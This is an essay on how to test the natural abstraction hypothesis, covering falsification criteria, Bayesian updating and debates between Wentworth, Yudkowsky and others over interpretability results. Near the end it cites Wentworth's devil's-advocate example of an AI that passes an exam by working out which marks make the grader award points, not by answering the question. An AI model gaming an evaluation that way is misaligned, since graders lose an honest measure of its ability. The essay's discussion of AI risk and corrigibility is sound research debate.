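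The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a successful and a failed defence of Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit the theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an eighth planet. They calculated where it should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein eventually explained the oddity. Both defences were fair when astronomers made them, because each included a prediction of where to find the new planet.

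Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly blame a failure on missing training data if their explanation is testable. For example, the claim that a network saw too little snow implies that it will form the abstraction after training on more pictures of snow. If defenders can't say what data was missing, their explanation only protects the hypothesis from refutation. Skeptics have to meet the same standard when they attribute agreement between networks to a hidden common cause.

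Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, thought that Popper was too quick to give up on theories. He pointed out that Newton's theory, when first published, couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. He argued that scientists protect the "hard core" of a research programme with a belt of adjustable assumptions, and that they are right to do so as long as the programme keeps predicting surprising new facts. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later. A programme degenerates when its defenders only explain failures after the event. Lakatos held that "there is no refutation without a better theory", and he wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades to develop.

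That is a good reason not to abandon the natural abstraction hypothesis over one bad result, and to include a named rival in every test. But there has to be a limit on explaining away bad results. In a story that Lakatos told elsewhere, an astronomer explains a planet's odd path by proposing an unseen second planet. When nobody finds it, he says a cloud of dust is hiding it, and when a satellite doesn't detect the cloud, he says a magnetic field disturbed the instruments. Each excuse is testable, so Popper's rule might allow it, but the astronomer never has to give up the theory. An experimenter can prevent this by listing the acceptable excuses beforehand and allowing one repair for each.

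### Results that would count against each claim

The table lists a result that would refute the falsifiable version of each of the four claims. A result counts only if all the controls listed beside it hold. The brackets give the opening words of the section that explains each control.

| Claim | Result that would count against it | Control that must hold first | Excuse that the control removes |
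|---|---|---|---|
| Subset | Networks that predict equally well rely on different summaries, and each new design adds many more to the list | Every network's data contain what the summaries describe (Separating a shared world) | One network never met the item |
| | | Larger networks and longer training no longer narrow the gap (Separating partial learning) | One network was too small or stopped too early |
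| | | The gap is wider than between random seeds, and than between two autoencoders trained on one model (Repeating training runs) | Chance or the extraction tool caused the difference |
| Discreteness | Systems use a continuous family of equally good abstractions, which shifts smoothly as their goals shift | Each system can store only one quantity (Stating the hypothesis) | The mixtures are separate items in rotated form |
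| | | The measurement error is much smaller than the gaps that proponents expect (Stating the hypothesis) | The measurement blurred separate items together |
| | | Further training no longer changes the mixtures (Separating partial learning) | The mixtures are a stage on the way to separate items |
| Learnability | A capable system has useful concepts that other capable systems can't learn or translate, even after training | The learners pass a test of general ability that doesn't involve those concepts (Stating the hypothesis) | The learners weren't general enough |
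| | | The learners get enough examples, and no shortcut solves the task (Separating partial learning) | The learners never needed the concepts |
| | | The learners can acquire made-up concepts of equal complexity (Comparing what models learn) | The concepts were too complex, or the teaching was poor |
| Human-and-model | Models that predict as well as people do yield human concepts no more easily than matched made-up categories | People agree on how to apply each concept (Comparing what models learn) | The word doesn't stand for a clear concept |
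| | | The readout finds known concepts of equal complexity (Measuring agreement) | The readout was too weak |

To test the subset claim, the experimenter also has to show that each network relies on its summaries. This means removing them one at a time and checking that predictions get worse. Otherwise the list could include things the networks encode but never use.

The last learnability control matters because defenders have always accepted that a much larger system may track more detail than a human brain can hold. That exception covers people's failure to learn the network's concepts if they also can't learn made-up concepts of the same complexity, but not if they learn the made-up ones easily.

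The table omits the controls for shared architecture and shared training algorithm because they matter mainly when networks agree. They keep a skeptic from attributing the agreement to the architecture or algorithm the networks share. Several of the controls in the table make it harder for a defender to explain away results that count against the hypothesis.

### How far each result should move a belief

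The evidence ratio shows how useful the controls are. For example, someone might assign a 50 percent probability to the hypothesis and 50 percent to the rival view that learners agree only because they share data, design or training. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Result | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if the rival is true | Ratio | New probability of the hypothesis |
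|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree after training on shared data | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Networks agree after training on unrelated data free of human selection | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Networks disagree, without controls | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 42% |
| Networks disagree, and all the controls hold | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 12.5% |

The last column is the starting odds multiplied by the ratio. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Agreement on shared data barely changes the odds because it isn't a risky prediction in Popper's sense.

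The difference between the two kinds of disagreement comes from the Duhem problem. Without controls, the four background assumptions might all hold only a third of the time, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that if any of them fails, disagreement has a probability of 0.7 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability of disagreement under the hypothesis is then

(1/3 × 0.1) + (2/3 × 0.7) = 0.5.

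Real controls are never certain to work. If checking raises the chance that each assumption holds from 76 to 95 percent, the chance that all four hold is 81 percent. The probability of disagreement under the hypothesis is then 0.21, and observing disagreement lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 23 percent, instead of the 12.5 percent it would reach if the controls were certain to work.

With the same numbers, people can reasonably blame different things for a failure. After a disagreement without controls, someone who was certain of the hypothesis should be 93 percent sure that at least one assumption had failed. Someone who was certain of the rival would stay at 67 percent, because the rival can explain the disagreement without a failed assumption. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, made rough calculations of this kind for cases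 where scientists can test several hypotheses only in combination.

Gershman (2019) argues that a person can rationally resist contrary evidence if they have a strong prior belief in the main hypothesis and favour extra assumptions that would make that evidence likely. Controlled results should still overcome that resistance. Someone who starts out 95 percent confident in the hypothesis should fall to 73 percent after one controlled result that disagrees with it, and to 28 percent after a second, independent one.

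Mayo objects that such calculations don't solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame. Strevens (2001) defends a Bayesian solution in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* but thinks the standard one begs the question. These objections are serious if researchers choose probabilities that suit them, but trial runs can provide some of the numbers instead. The 0.1 could be how often the whole procedure reports disagreement between networks trained on a simulated world with known common quantities. The 0.7 could be how often it reports disagreement between networks trained on worlds with nothing in common. Simulated worlds may be easier than the real one, so the estimates would still be rough.

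Setting the probabilities in advance also fixes what the opposite result would mean. Suppose agreement on unrelated data has a probability of 0.8 under the hypothesis and 0.2 under the rival. Failure to agree then has a probability of 0.2 under the hypothesis and 0.8 under the rival, and should lower the hypothesis's probability from 50 to 20 percent. A defender who wants to excuse such a failure can say beforehand that it has a probability of 0.5 even if the hypothesis is true, but agreement would then raise the hypothesis's probability only to 71 percent instead of 80.

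Likelihood ratios from several experiments can be multiplied only if the experiments don't share a flaw. Six independent disagreements without controls would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 12 percent, about as much as one disagreement with controls. If the same weak readout caused all six, together they would be little more evidence than a single uncontrolled disagreement.

### A plan to write before the experiment

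A proponent and a skeptic should agree on the plan, then date and publish it before anyone trains a network. This example tests the subset claim, and its numbers are invented.

1. Claim: Networks that learn to predict recordings of one region draw their summaries from a single limited stock, whatever their design.
2. Systems: Three architectures and two training objectives in every combination, which makes six designs. Each has ten random seeds at each of four sizes, for 240 networks in all. They train on recordings from cameras at random places, with no captions or filtering. Every network that reaches a set accuracy on new recordings counts, and the experimenter may not drop any of them afterwards.
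3. Controls: The extraction method finds at least nine of ten known quantities in a simulated world. Removing a summary makes the network's predictions worse. The largest networks can learn an extra task without getting worse at the original one. If a control fails, the result counts for neither side, and the experimenter may repair that control once.
4. Measure: Take one network of each design and list their distinct summaries, about 50 per network. Two summaries are the same if a linear readout can recover each from the other with at least 90 percent of its variance, on recordings that neither network has seen. Count how many new summaries the sixth network adds, averaged over seeds and over the order of the designs. Do the same for six networks of one design.
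5. Threshold: Fewer than 5 new summaries supports the claim, and more than 25 counts against it, provided that this is at least twice the figure for six networks of one design. Anything else leaves the question open. If networks picked their summaries at random from one stock, 5 would correspond to a stock of about 135 items and 25 to a stock of about 385, so these figures also define "limited".
6. Result that would change the author's mind: At the largest size, the sixth design adds more than 25 new summaries, three successive quadruplings in size haven't reduced that number, and a second group finds the same in another region. In trial runs, this happened 10 percent of the time when the networks had a common stock and 70 percent of the time when they didn't. The author starts at 50 percent and would go down to 12.5 percent.

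## How proponents and skeptics read the same results

Few of the people who argue about the hypothesis start out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth compared his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He guessed that most of their disagreements arise because Yudkowsky "basically rejects" the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 percent.

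If the rest of his probability goes to the hypothesis, he was 80 to 90 percent confident in it. If a controlled failure has the invented probabilities used earlier (0.1 if the hypothesis is true, 0.7 if it is false), seeing one should lower his confidence to between 36 and 56 percent.

He is confident in the hypothesis but not that AI will turn out well. In a passage from his 2023 plan, which a commenter quotes under *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he gives roughly a 10 percent chance that ordinary training will produce AI that pursues what people want, although he expected "the natural abstraction part to basically work". If natural abstraction fails, he thinks a 99 percent probability of doom is reasonable, because people couldn't reliably express any human goal in the AI's own concepts.

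In a 2021 comment, Wentworth estimated a probability of at least 85 percent that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values themselves are, partly because they differ so much between cultures.

### Electrons and effort

Wentworth based his account of Yudkowsky's view on a 2022 essay that described the contents of GPT-3 as very likely "incredibly alien". In his reply under Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky said the overlap between human and AI concepts would depend on the kind of concept. He expects some overlap in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, so he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and much less in what he calls reflective concepts, which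 depend on the mind that holds them.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy depends on the reader as well as the proof, and people judge it partly by their own sense of effort. An AI may have nothing like effort. Yudkowsky suggested that it might instead sort problems by how well they yield to seven kinds of method, with no general scale of difficulty. He allowed that the human concept might still be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI. He considers both human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, heavily reflective.

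Wentworth responded about a year and a half later, in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as people do. He thought, but wasn't confident, that an AI that has to predict people might still need a concept of what people find easy. He disagreed about corrigibility, which he had come to think might not be reflective at all. He thought it might resemble the way any instrumental goal has to leave room for the rest of a plan, and he expected that to be a very natural concept.

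Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether training can reliably point an AI at a goal its builders choose. Wentworth doubted that guess because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

### Other positions

Harwood credits convergence almost entirely to similarities between the systems. One person who replied to him thinks the hypothesis holds for systems that optimise something, under assumptions nobody has fully listed, and treats it as a useful way of looking at minds rather than a claim to rely on. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes the middle position that convergence can be robust in practice and still be "contingent and fragile" when the architecture or training changes.

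A commenter under Wentworth's post rejects the hypothesis but still expects powerful AIs to understand people well. On this view, human concepts produce some prediction error, and any system that makes much smaller errors must use very different concepts. Such a system could still work out what people mean, as a physicist can understand someone who thinks heavy objects fall faster.

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a group working on learning-theoretic alignment at the research organisation ALTER, thinks the agenda needs more learning theory. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, researchers need to work out which abstractions a learner can acquire, and how many examples and how much computation it needs to acquire them.

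The standard subset parity problem illustrates her concern. Suppose someone secretly picks 50 of 1,000 switches, and a lamp lights whenever an odd number of those 50 are on. A single bit summarises everything the switches reveal about the lamp. But if the switches are set at random, knowing 49 of the 50 reveals nothing about the lamp, so a learner that improves in small steps gets no sign of progress. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* uses this problem to argue that training time grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece of a solution that must be complete before it helps. The commenter hadn't worked this out in detail, but the parity problem is enough to show that ordinary training can fail to find a compact summary that exists.

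Wentworth answered a similar request by saying that efficient learning wouldn't prove convergence, since different systems might efficiently learn different things. That is true, but systems with limited data and computing power can't converge on something they can't learn, so the theory Kosoy wants could still rule out some candidates.

Kosoy also conjectures that certain kinds of agents in the same universe, with access to similar information, will eventually reach similar beliefs. She doesn't think this would be enough for natural abstractions, because two agents can have the same beliefs and organise them differently.

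### Images and text that agree only coarsely

Vision and language models group things similarly, but differ much more in finer details. This result is mainly relevant to the subset claim, and proponents can answer that the claim allows two models to share a category and record different details.

Wentworth was already describing the hypothesis in terms of subsets by 2022, so proponents didn't invent this defence to explain these results. But the subset claim is only compatible with the pattern. It doesn't predict which details two models will share, and it would fit agreement on much finer details equally well. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made the riskier prediction that capable models are converging on one representation of reality, and the weak agreement on details counts against that prediction.

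Skeptics point to the captions, which name broad categories and leave out most other details. This explains the pattern well, but *An Ontology of Representations* proposed shared human data as an explanation only after researchers had reported agreement. Harwood came closer to predicting the pattern in advance. In 2024 he argued that systems need similar senses to form similar abstractions, which suggests that a model trained on pixels and one trained on words would agree only weakly. He didn't say how weakly, or that they would still agree on broad categories.

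Gröger and colleagues, who corrected the similarity scores, weren't testing either side's forecast. Co-author Maria Brbić recalls in EPFL's article about the work, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, that they kept asking what the scores meant.

More detailed captions wouldn't distinguish between the two readings, because both imply that the models would agree in finer detail. The proponents' reading would gain support if two models agreed on a detail that people had neither described nor used to choose the data.

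A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* thinks proponents and skeptics are both partly wrong, and that the explanation "just shared data" understates how much the order of events in the world shapes what models learn. The commenter reports that shuffling the order of the data removed 95 percent of the signal in one model. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about sequence, but if the data are text, people chose much of that sequence too.

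Proponents don't accept every favourable result. In *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked what a 2025 paper on a universal geometry of embeddings (the lists of numbers with which models encode text) meant for the idea that AIs have alien concepts. When someone asked Wentworth whether the paper supported the hypothesis, he replied that people who write machine-learning papers usually aren't measuring what they think they are.

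### Features that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds find partly different features. This could count against the discreteness claim, because a fixed list of separate items should be the same each time.

In June 2024, before Paulo and Belrose reported this instability, a commenter on Wentworth's post argued that autoencoders had settled the dispute with Yudkowsky. Anthropic had extracted features from Claude Sonnet and OpenAI from GPT-4, and most of them looked like obvious human concepts. The commenter called this "pretty conclusive evidence" for Wentworth, but added that it wasn't surprising in models trained to predict human text.

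The OpenAI paper's first author replied that many people overrate how explainable such features are. Explaining a feature, in this author's sense, requires a rule for when it will be active and when it won't, and most features don't have a simple one. The autoencoder also reproduced GPT-4's activity imperfectly, even with 16 million features. Using that reproduction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power. One person who replied concluded that the results were weak evidence in either direction.

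People had doubted autoencoders before anyone knew how much their output depended on the random seed, although nobody in that exchange predicted the instability. Proponents who now blame the autoencoder have fairly good evidence, because Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed and varied only the autoencoders. But this defence also means giving up the 2024 argument, since its readable features came from the same kind of tool. The skeptical reading, that there is no fixed list of features to find, also came after the result. It is weakened by the fact that autoencoders miss separate features even in artificial data where the experimenters put them there.

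*Can SAEs capture neural geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests another source of instability. It describes autoencoders trained on artificial data containing shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips. In some settings a few features together served as coordinates for a whole shape, while in others the autoencoder split the shape into small patches and gave each its own feature. If a model represents hue as a circle, for instance, one autoencoder might divide the circle into twenty patches and another might divide it in different places. Their feature lists would then disagree even though the circle was the same.

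The discreteness claim is compatible with a circle of hues that looks continuous. The claim depends on whether systems track hue itself or some arbitrary mixture of hue and brightness.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If the autoencoder is at fault, a method that recovers whole shapes should give nearly the same list with every seed while describing the model's activity at least as accurately. If the model has no separate items, better methods should still divide its activity in arbitrary ways.

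### Arithmetic networks with different components

Networks trained on modular addition use different frequencies from a list of 56, depending on the seed. Proponents can read this as a small example of the subset claim, which Wentworth stated in 2022, before Chughtai and colleagues compared the networks. But the list follows from the mathematics, so the only uncertainty was whether each network would use just a few of the frequencies. Each network does use only a few, which supports the discreteness claim, although proponents hadn't specifically predicted it.

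The claim that all these networks share one algorithm has a better record. McCracken and colleagues fitted it to circuits that were already known, but their new prediction about how many frequencies networks learn later held. That counts as progress by Lakatos's standard, even though the theory began as a repair.

Skeptics correctly emphasise that nobody could have used one network to predict which frequencies the next would use. This is a weak objection to the subset claim, which does not imply that two systems will use the same items.

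### Where the forecasts differ

The table compares what Wentworth and Yudkowsky have said they expect to find inside a capable AI.

| Concept | Wentworth | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons | Much the same as the human concept | Noticeable overlap |
| What people find easy to understand | Perhaps shared, if the AI has to predict people | Large differences, though a counterpart is possible |
| The AI's own effort | Not used as people use theirs | Perhaps no such concept |
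| Human values | Uncertain | Large differences |
| Corrigibility | Probably natural, if it has a simple core | Heavily reflective, so large differences are likely |

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less than Wentworth's post suggests. Neither would be surprised if researchers found the concept of an electron in an AI, or failed to find a human-like sense of effort. Yudkowsky has even considered that corrigibility might have a simple core that aliens would also recognise.

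Values are a better place to look for a difference. One commenter on Wentworth's post expects any efficient predictor of human behaviour to represent human values fairly explicitly, because predicting people by treating them as though they pursue goals takes little computation. Another, under *The Plan − 2025 Update*, expects concepts such as love and humour to depend on the architecture of the human mind, and so to be less natural for an AI.

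Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't bear on this disagreement, because they compare models on captions, molecules, galaxies or photographs of objects, where both sides expect at least some overlap. Language models do encode social concepts, but they learned them from people's own descriptions.

A better test would train a model to predict what people do from recordings without speech or text. The commenter who expects explicit values should predict that a simple readout could recover what a person wants more easily than it could recover a matched made-up quantity. If the model predicted people well but the readout failed, that would favour Yudkowsky's view. If the readout succeeded, that would show only that the model represents human values as facts about people, since a system can model what people want without wanting it too.

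Concepts about action could also distinguish Yudkowsky's view from Wentworth's. Yudkowsky expects systems to disagree more about these concepts than about purely predictive ones, even without any reflection. An experimenter could test this by training a robot arm and a flying drone in the same building and comparing their concepts of "metal" and "graspable". Wentworth could accept that the drone has no use for "graspable", but he should expect it to learn the concept easily once it has to predict the arm.

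Proponents and skeptics also disagree about whether systems' abstractions will agree more or less as their environments become richer. Defenders who answered Harwood expect more agreement, because a fully general system needs nearly all of the natural abstractions. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* expects systems trained on chess to share many representations, but thinks that in a more open-ended game, such as Age of Empires, the representations will depend more on the path learning took. Researchers could test this by training networks from several seeds on increasingly open-ended games and measuring whether agreement rises or falls once all the networks play equally well.

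A similar experiment could test the view that very accurate systems must abandon human concepts. If that view is right, systems should match people more closely as they approach human accuracy and less closely once they pass it. Wentworth's view predicts that people's concepts should remain easy to find. The closest evidence is the slightly lower brain score of the largest network that Raugel and colleagues tested. This result is ambiguous, partly because a larger network isn't necessarily more accurate than a person.

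### Disagreements about words

Some people who reject the hypothesis expect powerful AIs to model the world in much the same way as one another but differently from humans. In the terms of Chan, Lang and Jenner, they accept something close to the subset claim and doubt the human-and-model claim. Calling them opponents of the whole hypothesis hides a large area of agreement.

The word "understand" causes similar confusion. A commenter asked Wentworth how an AI could deal with people without understanding human concepts. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, described an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by working out which marks on the paper would lead the grader to award points, without thinking about the question as a person would. The commenter replied that if the AI always behaved as though it understood, it was hard to see why the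 difference mattered.

The dispute between proponents and skeptics would be only about words if the behaviour were the same in every situation. It becomes factual if people want to read a goal out of the AI's internals, or if the AI's notion of a "company" differs from theirs in an untested case. Limiting how complicated the readout can be makes the dispute testable by experiment.

According to *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, much of the argument about convergence is over the level of description at which networks count as "the same". This fits the arithmetic case, where researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the networks match, because the networks use the same algorithm with different frequencies. It doesn't explain the dispute over seed-dependent features, where people who agree on the level of description still disagree about whether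 a better tool would make the features stable.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post found the hypothesis too unclear to be true or false, and preferred to discuss how likely AIs are to behave catastrophically in new situations. That avoids arguing about words, but leaves out why an AI would behave well or badly, which the four separate claims can help answer.
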